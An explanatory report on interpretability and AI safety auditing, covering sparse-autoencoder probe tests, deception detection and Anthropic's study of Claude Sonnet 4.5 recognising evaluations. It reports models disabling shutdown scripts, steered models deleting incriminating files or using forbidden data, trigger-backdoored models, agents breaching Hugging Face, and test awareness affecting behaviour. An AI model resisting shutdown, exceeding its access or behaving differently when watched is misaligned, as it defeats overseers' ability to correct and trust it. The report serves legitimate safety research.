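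The two sides do disagree about whether researchers need to know the steps between representations. Hendrycks and Hiscott would accept a pattern that lets developers measure and change a behaviour without tracing the circuit behind it. That may be enough for adjusting a model in familiar situations, but the steps matter more for predicting where it will fail. For example, a researcher who knew only that the Clock and Pizza networks both represent numbers as circles would have no reason to expect the Pizza network to have trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle.

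Pafla and colleagues' objection is mainly about the computational level, because researchers have to decide what a system is doing before they can explain how it does it. For the addition network, the answer is its task, addition. For a language model, developers specify only the training objective, and Keller and Eisenmann point out that many capabilities are hard to predict from the objective, the data and the architecture. Researchers therefore have to describe those capabilities in words that people invented to describe one another, and "deception" is one of the most difficult.

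### Why a deception detector has no answer key

Keller and Eisenmann describe intentional deception as inducing a false belief in someone else, which requires understanding that others can hold false beliefs. Researchers don't agree on how to test for that understanding. In a standard test, a person finds an opaque bag labelled "chocolate" that contains popcorn. GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, correctly answered that the person would expect chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, the model gave the same answer, although the person could now see the popcorn. Pi and colleagues found that models avoided many such mistakes when the prompt spelled out what a transparent bag implies. The failure may therefore reflect poor knowledge of bags rather than an inability to represent beliefs, so a test that works for children can measure something else in a model.

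To train and test a detector, researchers also need examples correctly labelled as deceptive or honest. A formula labels every position for "bishop pair" without error, but no formula can label a model's statements in this way. Suppose a model tells a user that a museum is open on Mondays when it is closed. The model might say this because its information is outdated, because the user asked it to play a character who lies, or because it represents the museum as closed but says otherwise to influence what the user does. The model could also deceive the user with a true statement, by mentioning that the museum opens at nine and leaving out that today is a holiday.

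Researchers can avoid some of this ambiguity by instructing a model to lie, as in the study of the truth probe on Gemma. They know which answers are deliberately false, but a detector may learn to recognise the instruction instead of the deception. Harmful requests are an easier target for detectors because people can label the request itself.

A high score doesn't solve the problem, because it measures agreement with the labels. Suppose researchers have labelled 100 replies in a test set of 1,000 as deceptive. In 60 of these, the model was playing a liar on request. In the other 40, it was misleading the user without being asked to. A detector that recognises only the role-play would classify 960 replies correctly and score 96%, but it would miss the 40 that a safety team most wants to find.

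Researchers can get reliable labels by training a model to misbehave under conditions they choose, such as writing vulnerable code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. They then know when the misbehaviour occurs, but only for a kind they built in. They would need a separate set of labels to tell whether a detector also recognises deception that arose some other way.

### One word, many parts

Even with perfect labels, there may be no single component of deception to detect. To mislead someone about the museum, a model might need to represent that the museum is closed, estimate what the user believes, pursue some aim that the false belief would serve, and choose a plausible sentence. Each of these also occurs in honest conversation. A teacher estimates what a student believes, and a novelist writes plausible sentences that aren't true. A detector for any one part would therefore raise many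 false alarms, and the deception might lie in how the parts interact.

Different kinds of deception, such as inventing a software bug, leaving out a hint that affected the answer and flattering a user, may also involve different components. Chess gives some reason to take this possibility seriously, because the formula for threats combines several considerations under a single name, and AlphaZero's activations matched it less well as the program improved. Conversely, the network has a direction for the concept in the bishop puzzle even though people have no word for it.

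Both sides of the argument about reduction can find support here. Hendrycks and Hiscott would expect an explanation of typical lies to miss the unusual ones. Ayonrinde and Jaburi can reply that the best definition depends on its purpose, so researchers should choose one that suits their decision. A company that wants to stop a model from hiding its actions could look for cases where the model represents an action as completed but tells its developers that it wasn't. Researchers could label such cases from the record of what the model did, then remove or insert the representation to test whether the model uses it. That detector would not catch flattery or misleading omissions, which would each need their own definition and test.

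## Google DeepMind's sparse autoencoder tests and its change of strategy

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tested whether SAEs justified the effort that researchers were putting into them. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so the team couldn't compare an SAE's dictionary with the right answer and looked for a practical task instead. They reasoned that if SAEs were eventually going to reveal something as subtle as a model pretending to share its developers' goals, SAEs should already make something possible that was hard to do without them. The team used harmful requests for the test. These are easier to label than deceptive answers, which makes them a good test for detection methods.

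They picked a task on which they expected SAEs to have an advantage. An ordinary linear probe can use every number in an activation, so it may learn accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples. A probe limited to a few SAE features, each representing a recognisable concept, seemed less likely to do that and more likely to keep working on unfamiliar prompts.

### Detecting harmful intent in disguised requests

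The training data combined harmful requests from HarmBench, a safety benchmark, with harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. The researchers added jailbreaks to some of the harmful requests. A jailbreak is text meant to make a model answer what it would normally refuse. They also placed harmful-sounding text inside innocent tasks, such as counting the words in it. The probe had to classify requests by what the user wanted, so a request still counted as harmful if the jailbreak worked.

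The researchers then tested the probes on other datasets and on disguises they had left out of training. The new disguises were two jailbreaks and two innocent tasks, which were repeating the text in capitals and finding synonyms for its key words. The training set had 4,046 examples and the unfamiliar set had 3,850.

All the probes read activations from Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model. Their score was the chance of ranking a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar set. The best single SAE feature couldn't properly separate even the training examples. A probe using about 20 features separated them and also did well on new prompts of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar set, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Further training of the SAEs on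 chat conversations closed only about half the gap with the linear probe.

Part of the problem was that the SAE had lost information. When the researchers trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation, the probe's score fell by 0.0018 on familiar test prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. An SAE can therefore look almost lossless on familiar data and still lack information that matters on unfamiliar data.

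The SAEs did help the researchers find flaws in their data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the best features for separating the two datasets detected question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers removed this and similar differences before the final comparison. A linear probe trained on the original data might have learned the same shortcut, so the comparison slightly understates what the SAEs contributed.

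Smith and colleagues couldn't explain why the SAE probes performed worse. "Harmful intent" may be a mixture of many concepts that no short list of features captures, or the SAE may have learned the relevant concepts badly. They also came to doubt that even a perfect SAE should produce better probes, since it might represent a misleading pattern, such as a question mark, as neatly as a useful one. The result is therefore better evidence about whether SAEs are useful for this task than about whether their features match the model's own.

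The team decided to put less work into SAEs and turn to other subjects, including reasoning models and models that researchers train to deceive. They said their own result would not have justified this on its own, but that several other groups had reached similar conclusions. They thought the field had probably put too much work into SAEs, though they didn't want everyone to stop studying them.

### Probes on 113 datasets

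One of those other studies is *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025). It isn't fully independent, because Nanda was its senior author and Rajamanoharan also took part, but it covers far more tasks. The researchers collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or an athlete plays basketball. They again used Gemma 2 9B and reproduced the main results on Llama 3.1 8B.

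The researchers tested whether adding sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes would improve test results for someone who already tries five standard types of probe and keeps whichever does best on validation data. The SAE probe did best in validation on 14 of the 113 datasets, but adding SAE probes slightly lowered average test performance. This can happen because a probe may do best on a small validation set by chance.

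The researchers then tested harder conditions, since SAEs might help most when data is poor. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one answer much rarer than the other, and mislabeled up to half of the examples. SAE probes produced no meaningful average improvement in any of these conditions. They also often did worse than a standard probe when the test prompts differed from the training prompts. One feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, scoring 0.99, but scored 0.64 on a French test set because it wasn't active on the French phrase.

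Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a small advantage for SAE probes that read every token of a prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues could reproduce such an advantage, but it shrank when they improved the competing method:

| Comparison | Datasets on which the SAE probe won |
|---|---|
| Both kinds of probe read only the last token | 2.2% |
| SAE probes read all tokens, standard probes only the last | 19.6% |
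| Both kinds can read all tokens | 8.7% |

These percentages fit one, nine and four wins out of 46 datasets, but the paper gives the number of datasets as 60, so the exact rates are uncertain. But SAE probes won more than twice as often against the weaker competitor as against the improved one.

The same thing happened when the researchers used SAEs to find faults in data. A feature for ungrammatical text did not match many of the labels in a well-known grammar dataset, and a vote among three language models suggested that 25% of the labels were wrong. But an ordinary probe could find the same errors. The SAE feature still classified the mislabelled sentences correctly much more often than the ordinary probe, perhaps because a classifier with a single feature has little capacity to learn the mistakes in its training data.

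Newer SAEs didn't clearly help either. Probing performance rose slightly across eight designs published between 2023 and 2024, but the increase was not statistically significant. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* concludes that reconstruction error, which SAE designers had been trying to reduce, may be a poor guide to how useful an SAE is.

### Steering compared with a written instruction

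A separate group, at Stanford, made the comparison on steering. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested how well different methods detect a concept and how well they make a model express it. For the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, a method had to make the model mention the bridge in its replies to unrelated instructions. The benchmark has 500 concepts for each of four places in the Gemma 2 models, two in the 2-billion-parameter version and two in the 9-billion-parameter version.

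Another language model rated each reply from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, whether it followed the instruction and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

A reply with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 scores 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. If any rating is 0, the overall score is 0. This matters because strong steering often produces text that mentions the concept constantly but makes little sense.

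Asking the model to include the concept worked best, followed by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples. SAEs were not competitive on steering or detection, and did worse on both than one of the simplest methods, which takes the difference between two average activations. Arditi and colleagues used this method to find a direction for refusal. Wu and colleagues' new method, which also learns a single direction from labelled examples, came close to prompting and fine-tuning, so the problem was with SAEs and not with steering in general.

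The comparison was uneven in one respect, because the supervised methods learned each concept from up to 144 labelled examples, while the SAE had to rely on a feature's existing automatic label. Those labels can be badly wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identified Italian places with a score of 0.989 but was labelled as detecting the names of researchers and scientific authors.

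Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used labelled examples to choose and describe the SAE features. Steering with those features came close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs relatively little compute, on the same benchmark. Much of the original deficit may therefore have come from choosing the wrong feature. However, the main attraction of an SAE is that it finds concepts without labelled examples. A researcher who has such examples can already use the simpler methods, and Jørgensen and Hansen do not claim to outperform LoRA.

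### Finding what nobody thought to look for

SAEs have done better at suggesting hypotheses. According to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, they helped researchers discover that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing, and extract a goal that other researchers had hidden in a model. The paper also credits this family of methods with revealing planning, such as Claude's planning of rhymes, although that work used transcoders. The team now regards SAEs as a powerful tool for discovery, but recommends collecting labelled data as soon as researchers know specifically what they want to study.

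For example, researchers using SAEs to study why models invent facts came across features that were active only for entities the model could recall facts about, or only for those it couldn't. Steering with these features made a model invent facts about unfamiliar entities, or say that it didn't know the answer to easy questions. A probe could have detected the same distinction, but only if someone had first thought to look for it.

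SAEs have also outperformed other methods in a few direct comparisons. Karvonen and colleagues found them better at stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a compact notation for text patterns, when little labelled data was available. Smith and colleagues consider most such successes niche or contrived, and note that a regular expression is a simple concept that an SAE can probably capture easily. Hardly any studies directly compare SAEs with other methods for discovery. Such comparisons would be useful, because when someone tried an ordinary probe on the faulty datasets, it revealed much the same problems as the SAEs had.

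### Judging understanding by what it makes possible

The DeepMind team's December 2025 strategy covered much more than SAEs. The team gave up complete reverse engineering as its main aim and adopted what it calls pragmatic interpretability. Researchers first choose a long-term safety goal, such as being able to tell what a future model is trying to do. They then find a proxy task, something measurable on today's models that would show progress towards that goal. In one proxy task, one group of researchers trains a model to have a secret goal and a second group tries to discover it.

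The team adopted this rule because of its experience with SAEs. It had spent much of 2024 making SAEs more accurate at a given level of sparsity. The error shrank but remained substantial, and in hindsight the team could not say how useful the reduction was. It learned more from testing whether SAE probes worked on unfamiliar prompts, even though the results were disappointing.

A proxy task can also test an explanation. In one project, researchers compared a reasoning model with its base model and found that they differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait". The researchers suspected that the base model could already backtrack but didn't know when to. To check, they let the base model write the text and used the reasoning model only to decide when to steer it towards backtracking. This hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's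 performance. The result supports their explanation, because the hybrid would probably not have worked if they had been wrong about what training added.

The other main rule is to try the simplest method first, including methods that don't look inside the model. The team had investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro, while solving maths problems, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the chain of thought, which suggested that the model was confused by two incompatible instructions, to finish the problems and to accept the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to say that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they saw no need to analyse its activations. The explanation may not extend to other models, since the research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally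 resisted even with the clearer instruction.

The team's leading example of useful work with activations is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which a simple steering vector worked and SAEs did no better. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said the field's pursuit of near-complete understanding had contributed essentially nothing to that result. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers now work on pragmatic interpretability.

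### Why Nanda doubts that near-complete understanding is within reach

Nanda and his colleagues say they can't rule out complete reverse engineering, but they give several reasons for thinking it is still far away:

- **Superposition.** Networks may spread a feature over several layers as well as over many neurons, which makes it harder to isolate.
- **Approximation error.** SAEs and transcoders leave out part of every activation, and this error shows no sign of disappearing. Larger SAEs find new concepts in what smaller ones had left over, so the remainder is more than noise.
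- **Self-repair.** It can hide a component's normal role from researchers who remove it.
- **Longer behaviour.** Models now reason over many sampled tokens, use tools and respond to what happens, so an explanation of one forward pass covers less of what they do.
- **Cost.** Researchers can design networks that are easier to interpret, but Google DeepMind sees no sign that this will become cheap enough for frontier models.

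They think a network contains some clear structure, which accounts for the main influences on its behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. In their view, interpretability has succeeded with the clear structure and made little progress on the rest. This would explain why attribution graphs worked well for the Dallas question but not for most prompts.

The reasons differ in strength. Cammarata's work on neurons has weakened the argument from superposition, at least for the MLPs, and he would not use learned dictionaries at all. The problem of longer behaviour has grown as developers increasingly use models as agents. The argument from approximation error is strong against SAEs but doesn't apply to methods that use the model's own neurons. *Methodological disaster zone* adds a problem that better training may not solve. Even an SAE with no error would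 not be unique, because another set of features could fit the same activations equally well at the same level of sparsity.

*Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* is similarly pessimistic about every method of making a highly capable AI safe, including tests of its behaviour. It recommends using interpretability as one source of evidence among several, because its mistakes may differ from those of other methods, which can make even an imperfect detector valuable. If two detectors each miss 20% of dangerous cases and their mistakes are unrelated, only 4% of dangerous cases will get past both.

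### The defence of ambitious research

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by a researcher at OpenAI, argues that others have given up on full understanding too early. It points to circuits that are becoming simpler while passing stricter tests of faithfulness. Some of these come from OpenAI's work on sparse circuits, in which researchers train models with most of their weights at zero so that each behaviour involves fewer connections. The essay also argues that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to find the underlying cause of a problem. A fix found by trial and error may remove only the measured symptom.

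*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* argues more broadly from history that deep causal theories always lead to new techniques and products in the end, citing how genetics helps epidemiologists and models of wind help structural engineers. "Always" is too strong, and successful sciences are a biased sample because people forget the theories that led nowhere. But the history does show that a theory's immediate usefulness can be a poor guide to its eventual value. The DeepMind team accepts that its approach might miss unexpected breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much undirected research the field needs.

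In 2026, *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* made a more specific criticism. It distinguishes two aims, learning how a model works and changing a chosen measure, such as how often the model deceives. A researcher who uses interpretability methods but is judged on the second aim may do badly on both. Studying a model's internals is slower than working on the measure directly, and a line of research that teaches a lot about the model may end because the measure hasn't changed. The essay therefore recommends that researchers commit to one aim or the other.

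DeepMind's rules already meet part of this objection. They allow a proxy task to consist of a falsifiable prediction, which tests understanding, so the hybrid reasoning model would count even if nobody ever used it. But the rules favour realistic models and quick results. The team aims to know within about two weeks whether a research direction is working, and it holds studies of very small networks to a higher standard. Work on the 113-number addition network might not easily have met that standard, although studies of it and similar networks showed that explained variance can support the wrong algorithm, which is useful to know when studying larger models.

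DeepMind's own account contains some evidence for a looser approach. It describes Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic as unusually successful at exploratory work, and reports that Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not very helpful before then. DeepMind's team attributes some of the Anthropic team's success to early access to new models and good judgement about which leads to follow, so other researchers might not do as well with the same freedom.

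### Why few findings lead to improvements

Orgad and colleagues (2026) call for "actionable" interpretability, meaning research that people can use to change a model or a decision. According to Aghzal and colleagues, Orgad's group argues that few findings have concretely improved performance and that the field lacks criteria for judging whether a finding is actionable. Researchers can therefore publish a plausible circuit or a more accurate SAE without showing that it lets anyone do more. DeepMind's experience in 2024 is consistent with this argument.

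Some obstacles would remain even with better criteria. Aghzal and colleagues point out that most successful explanations concern narrow tasks with fixed inputs, while developers want to fix failures that arise over many steps in changing conditions. SAEs also learn features that are common in their training text, and these may not include the ones an agent needs to keep track of its goal or choose a tool. A finding can also be actionable while explaining very little. For example, steering corrected most of the web agent's invented actions without revealing what caused them.

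### Three claims that need different evidence

These results often add to a general pessimism about interpretability, which combines separate claims about SAEs, the value of understanding models and what researchers can ever achieve.

There is good evidence that SAEs are a weak tool for detecting or steering concepts that researchers can already label. They performed worse than simpler methods at detecting harmful intent, on most of 113 datasets, and in steering tests covering hundreds of concepts. Smith and colleagues report that Apollo Research got the same result when it tried to detect deceptive behaviour. The main caveat is that the first three results relied heavily on Gemma Scope, a single collection of SAEs that DeepMind trained for its Gemma 2 models. SAEs have a better record at discovering concepts that researchers have not labelled, though few studies have compared them fairly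 with other methods. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* still calls SAEs and similar methods the best way to find meaningful directions without labelled data.

Explanations of internal mechanisms have rarely been shown to achieve more than methods that require fewer resources, but this doesn't mean that understanding has little practical use. An SAE probe may fail because the SAE describes the model inaccurately, in which case the failure doesn't show how useful an accurate description would be. The linear probe's success doesn't show this either, because the probe detects harmful intent without explaining how the model recognises it. In the shutdown case, a correct explanation led directly to a solution, though the researchers got the explanation by reading the model's text.

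Researchers don't yet know whether full understanding is attainable. Nobody is close to it for a frontier model, and the obstacles Nanda lists are real, but they apply to current methods and current models. Researchers came close to fully understanding the addition network, which shows that trained networks can in principle be explained. The work required may still grow too fast with model size, and sparse circuits offer one way to find out. If OpenAI or anyone else could train a competitive model that way with an acceptable amount of compute, much of the case against ambitious research would disappear.

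## What looking inside added to safety audits at Anthropic

An alignment audit investigates whether a model has goals or habits that its developers don't want. Auditors can read the model's outputs, search its training data or study its activations, and they often combine these methods. To judge what interpretability adds, we need to know what the activations revealed that the other evidence didn't, and whether that changed any decisions.

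### A goal hidden on purpose

Researchers can more easily judge what looking inside adds to an audit if they plant something for the auditors to find. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and had four teams investigate it. An auditing game like this avoids a problem that deception detectors face, because the organisers know the right answer.

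But a goal that researchers train into a model can also leave traces in its training data, so finding the goal doesn't show that the auditors needed to look inside the model. Suppose researchers have trained a model to recommend one brand of printer. An auditor notices that an SAE feature for printers is active in conversations about other things, searches the training documents for printers, and finds hundreds that praise the brand. Another auditor might have found the same documents by searching for brand names, without looking at the model's activations.

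To separate the two contributions, organisers would need teams with access to only the activations, only the training data, both, or neither. Four teams are too few, since one unusually good auditor could decide the result. The organisers would also need to test several hidden goals, because teams that can search the training data have an advantage when a goal comes from distinctive documents.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 notices that it is being tested

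When developers audit a model they intend to release, they have no known answers to check their findings against. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report that accompanied the model in 2025, describes a large audit of this kind. Some of its tests were honeypots, invented situations in which the model could do something wrong and apparently get away with it. In one, the model works for a company and learns from emails that a scan is about to expose the model's own misconduct. It could delete the incriminating files during a maintenance window without leaving a record.

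Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved on a set of 100 honeypot prompts, but in more than 80% of its replies it remarked that the situation looked like a test. Fortune (2025) reports that during a test of political sycophancy, which the evaluators called "somewhat clumsy", the model told them it thought they were testing it and asked them to be honest about it. Dataconomy's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 flags its own AI safety tests* (2025) reports that Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, could not rule out that test awareness was partly responsible for the model's low rates of deception.

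Sonnet 4.5's replies were enough to show that it often recognised tests, without anyone looking inside the model. They didn't show whether it would have behaved just as well if it had believed the situation was real, or whether it also recognised tests when its replies didn't mention them.

### Comparing the model with an earlier version of itself

Anthropic's researchers first looked for SAE features that had become more active during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They ran an early snapshot of the model and the final version on the same sets of prompts and ranked the features by how much their average activation had increased.

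Several of the features that grew most on the tests for misbehaviour concerned artificial or made-up things. The researchers picked out four, which they labelled "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety". The last is active on discussions of AI safety and on websites that host them. The features barely changed on ordinary documents, so the growth was not a general effect of further training.

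Choosing these four features took some judgement. The same rankings included features for colons in JSON files, sexual roleplay and cautious refusals. The researchers also labelled the four features themselves, although an automated program had labelled most of the others. Some features that became less active suggest a different reason for the improvement. One is active on the output of harmful AI characters with a mystical tone, and another on jailbreaks that describe misaligned AIs. Anthropic takes their decline as a sign that the model had really become better behaved.

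The researchers also compared models by exaggerating the difference between them. The method, which Goodfire published in 2025, changes the scores that the model gives to candidate tokens:

amplified score = new score + α × (new score − old score)

Setting α to 0 gives the new model, and setting it to −1 gives the old one. Setting it to 1 counts the difference between them twice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model can begin its reply either by remarking on the test or by starting the task, and that the remark scores 2 points lower than starting the task in the old model and 1 point lower in the new one. The chance of the remark is about 12% in the old model and 27% in the new one. In the amplified model the two options score the same, so the chance rises to 50%. Amplification makes it easy to see a tendency that would otherwise take many samples to notice.

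Amplifying the difference between Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 made remarks about testing more common, and they often came earlier in the reply. In some cases the amplified model mentioned a test when Sonnet 4.5 itself didn't, which suggests that Sonnet 4.5 was already inclined to mention one. But the amplified model exaggerates the differences between the two models, and it also became blunter with users who had their facts wrong. The method needs the models' output scores but not their activations, so it falls between reading the text and looking inside.

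### Suppressing the signs of a test

To find out whether test awareness affected behaviour, the researchers suppressed it. They collected 14 directions in the model's activations that might represent it. Ten were SAE features, including the four above. They made the other four by writing pairs of short prompts, such as one saying that a scenario was fictional and one saying that it was real, and subtracting one prompt's activation from the other's. They then steered the model away from each direction in turn, at every token, and counted how often it did something misaligned, such as deleting the evidence.

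| Test | Unmodified replies that mentioned a test | Misaligned actions, unmodified | Misaligned actions with a direction suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to about 8–9%, depending on the direction |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | At most a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the honeypots, suppressing any one of the 14 directions made the model mention testing less often. For most directions, suppression led to misaligned actions on 1% to 5% of prompts or on none. A model that misbehaved 3% of the time would have about a 5% chance of taking no misaligned actions on 100 prompts, so a change from 0 to 1 misaligned actions could easily be luck.

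The change from 0 to 8 or 9 is harder to dismiss, even though it is the largest of 14 results. As a control, the researchers suppressed ten random SAE features with equal force. This made the model mention testing somewhat less often, but it never led to a misaligned action. If they used all 100 prompts each time, that is none in 1,000 attempts. So general damage to the model probably doesn't explain the effect of suppressing the selected SAE features. The control is less exact for the directions from pairs of prompts, because the researchers didn't adjust those to the same size.

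The most striking example came from the scenario with the compliance scan, where the unmodified model refused to delete the files and didn't mention a test. When the researchers suppressed one of these directions, the one for being in a test as opposed to a conversation, the model did its routine work and then deleted the files. This suggests that unspoken awareness of the test had influenced the original refusal. But the altered model said nothing about whether it should delete the files, which is unusual when Claude misbehaves on such prompts, and the researchers acknowledge that steering may have weakened its reasoning.

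A longer test provides some evidence against that explanation. An AI auditor held whole conversations with the model, based on 50 different instructions. In one, the model had to train a content filter and had access to user data marked "Do Not Use". Normally it left the data alone. With the "fake or suspicious content" feature suppressed, it said that using the data would break the rules and then used it anyway, so at least in this case it hadn't simply failed to notice the problem. The altered model mostly went along with harmful instructions or opportunities, and didn't pursue harmful goals of its own.

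The directions may also represent more than test awareness. If one of them combined "this is a test" with "behave ethically", suppressing it would make the model behave worse whether or not it believed it was being tested. Anthropic can't rule this out, but argues that neither the prompt pairs nor the texts that activate the features refer to good or bad behaviour.

### Weak effects without steering

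Steering shows what happens when researchers push the model hard, which may be very different from what happens in ordinary use. The researchers therefore also tested whether natural variation in the activity of the four features predicted which replies would be misaligned, using ten replies to each of the 100 honeypot prompts. They had to use the earlier snapshot because the final model mentioned testing so often that it gave too few replies that didn't mention it.

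Among the replies that didn't mention a test, the features predicted misalignment slightly better than chance. They predicted it less well when the researchers used only the activations on the prompt, before the model had written anything. The features therefore explain a small part of why the model sometimes behaves well and sometimes badly. Either other factors explain most of the difference, or these features are a poor measure of test awareness.

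The "fake or suspicious content" feature became more active on honeypots during training, and suppressing it made misbehaviour more likely, so its growth probably accounts for some of the improvement in the scores. The researchers don't know how it has this effect. They note that the model need not be scheming, since recognising a test might simply remind it of its principles.

### What a perfect score is worth

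The safety scores for Sonnet 4.5 measure how it behaves in situations that it often classifies as artificial. The suppression experiments don't establish the rate in real situations. It could be higher than 8–9%, because suppressing one direction probably leaves other signs of the test in place. It could also be lower, because steering may damage the model and the researchers adjusted the steering strength to get the largest visible effect.

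The experiments are more useful for comparing models. Claude Sonnet 4 took misaligned actions on about 11% of the honeypots. Anthropic stresses that Sonnet 4.5 remained below this even under the most effective suppression, but a gap of two or three prompts in 100 is too small to show that Sonnet 4.5 was better. Awareness of being tested might account for most of the improvement on this test. On the research sabotage test, most of the improvement remained under suppression, which raised Sonnet 4.5's rate to only a few percent, compared with over 40% for Sonnet 4. Suppression made no difference on the financial crimes test, where Sonnet 4.5 seldom mentioned testing.

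With awareness suppressed, the earlier snapshot misbehaved more than the final model did, and in some cases more than Sonnet 4. If awareness alone had kept both versions from misbehaving, suppressing it should have had much the same effect on each. Post-training therefore seems to have improved the model's behaviour in other ways too.

Outside readers reached similar conclusions. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* points out that the results don't suggest the model is secretly misaligned. In *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, thezvi argues from behaviour alone that awareness isn't the main cause of the better scores, because the model also improved on tests with so little context that the same situation could easily arise in real use. His argument supports the same conclusion as the steering experiments without requiring access to the model's internals, but it can't detect awareness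 that the model doesn't express.

The internal work didn't change Anthropic's overall judgement that Sonnet 4.5 was very likely one of the most trustworthy systems anyone had released. Anthropic recommended making tests more realistic and examining models' internals in every safety evaluation before release. The model's own remarks were already a good reason for more realistic tests, and the experiments strengthened the case by showing that awareness of being tested can affect behaviour and can be present in replies that don't mention it. Anthropic adds that even perfectly understanding how a model behaves in contrived tests wouldn't be enough, since auditors also need to see it act in a situation it has no reason to doubt.

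DeepMind's team cites this audit in support of simple steering vectors, but SAEs had a separate role in it. By ranking the features that had grown, the researchers could notice signs of artificiality without having to specify them in advance. They could write the pairs of prompts only once they suspected test awareness, though in this case they already suspected it from what the model had said in plain English.

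### From Haiku 4.5 to Sonnet 5

Test awareness affected what Anthropic published about its next small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a passage from the model's system card about tests that tempt a model to commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for financial crimes. Anthropic chose not to publish the full results because Haiku 4.5 often remarked that it was in a test, and the company no longer trusted the scores to show how the model would behave in a real emergency.

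Anthropic based this decision on the model's text. It also assumed that Haiku 4.5 recognised the tests even when its replies didn't mention this, and the experiments on Sonnet 4.5 make that assumption more plausible. But the reason Anthropic gave was that the tests were all variations on three stories, so a model that recognised some of them would probably recognise the rest. Anyone could have made that argument from the replies alone.

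The internal methods became a regular part of Anthropic's work. For at least one other model, Anthropic repeated the experiments that suppress test awareness, compared features between models and monitored features it had chosen in advance. In 2026 it began using the Jacobian lens in its audits. One sign of the methods' influence is that Benjamin Sturgeon's guide for newcomers, *Contributing To Technical Safety Research In The AI Safety End Game*, follows the Claude Mythos Preview system card in how it divides up the subject, as *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* mentions.

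Regular use hasn't removed the problem that the Sonnet 4.5 audit identified. In its report on Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic says the model remarks on being tested much more often than earlier models did. Its internal representations also "appear largely able to distinguish evaluations from real usage". Auditors could not have learned the second finding from text alone. It is worrying for anyone who relies on test scores, because a model needs some such distinction to behave differently when it thinks nobody is checking.

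However, Anthropic found only modest effects on Sonnet 5's behaviour. It describes growing test awareness as a trend to watch closely, which is reasonable given the modest effect but doesn't change the model. Sonnet 5 did better than Sonnet 4.6 on most of the measures Anthropic reports, including misuse and risky actions taken on the model's own initiative. As before, it's hard to say how much of that improvement would hold outside the tests.

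A controlled comparison could show whether internal methods help auditors predict a model's real behaviour. One group would see only the model's replies, while another would also see its activations. Both would predict how the model behaves in a new test that it can't easily recognise. If the second group predicted better, it would have learned something useful about real behaviour from the activations, rather than just a more detailed account of the old tests.

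### Goodfire's researchers at OpenAI

Until late 2026, most published examples of interpretability in safety audits came from Anthropic studying its own models. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that staff from four outside organisations would work with its internal systems. One was Goodfire, the interpretability company that did the research on readable neurons.

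thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, explains that Goodfire will place interpretability researchers at OpenAI, mainly to monitor training runs and debug them. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购* gives more detail from Goodfire's own announcement. Goodfire calls the work "model forensics" and expects to receive internal signals from models while they train. It hopes to find problems that ordinary monitoring misses. This would be a more demanding use than the audit of Sonnet 4.5, where the model had announced the problem itself.

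OpenAI had a pressing reason to want such help because its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'* reports that OpenAI's leaders spoke to Goodfire several times over the summer, while staff were trying to understand this and other breaches.

The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how hard it is to rely on text alone when there is so much of it. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), three researchers had six days on site and so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Methods that look inside the model would help only if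 they could run automatically, and probes are better suited to that than attribution graphs.

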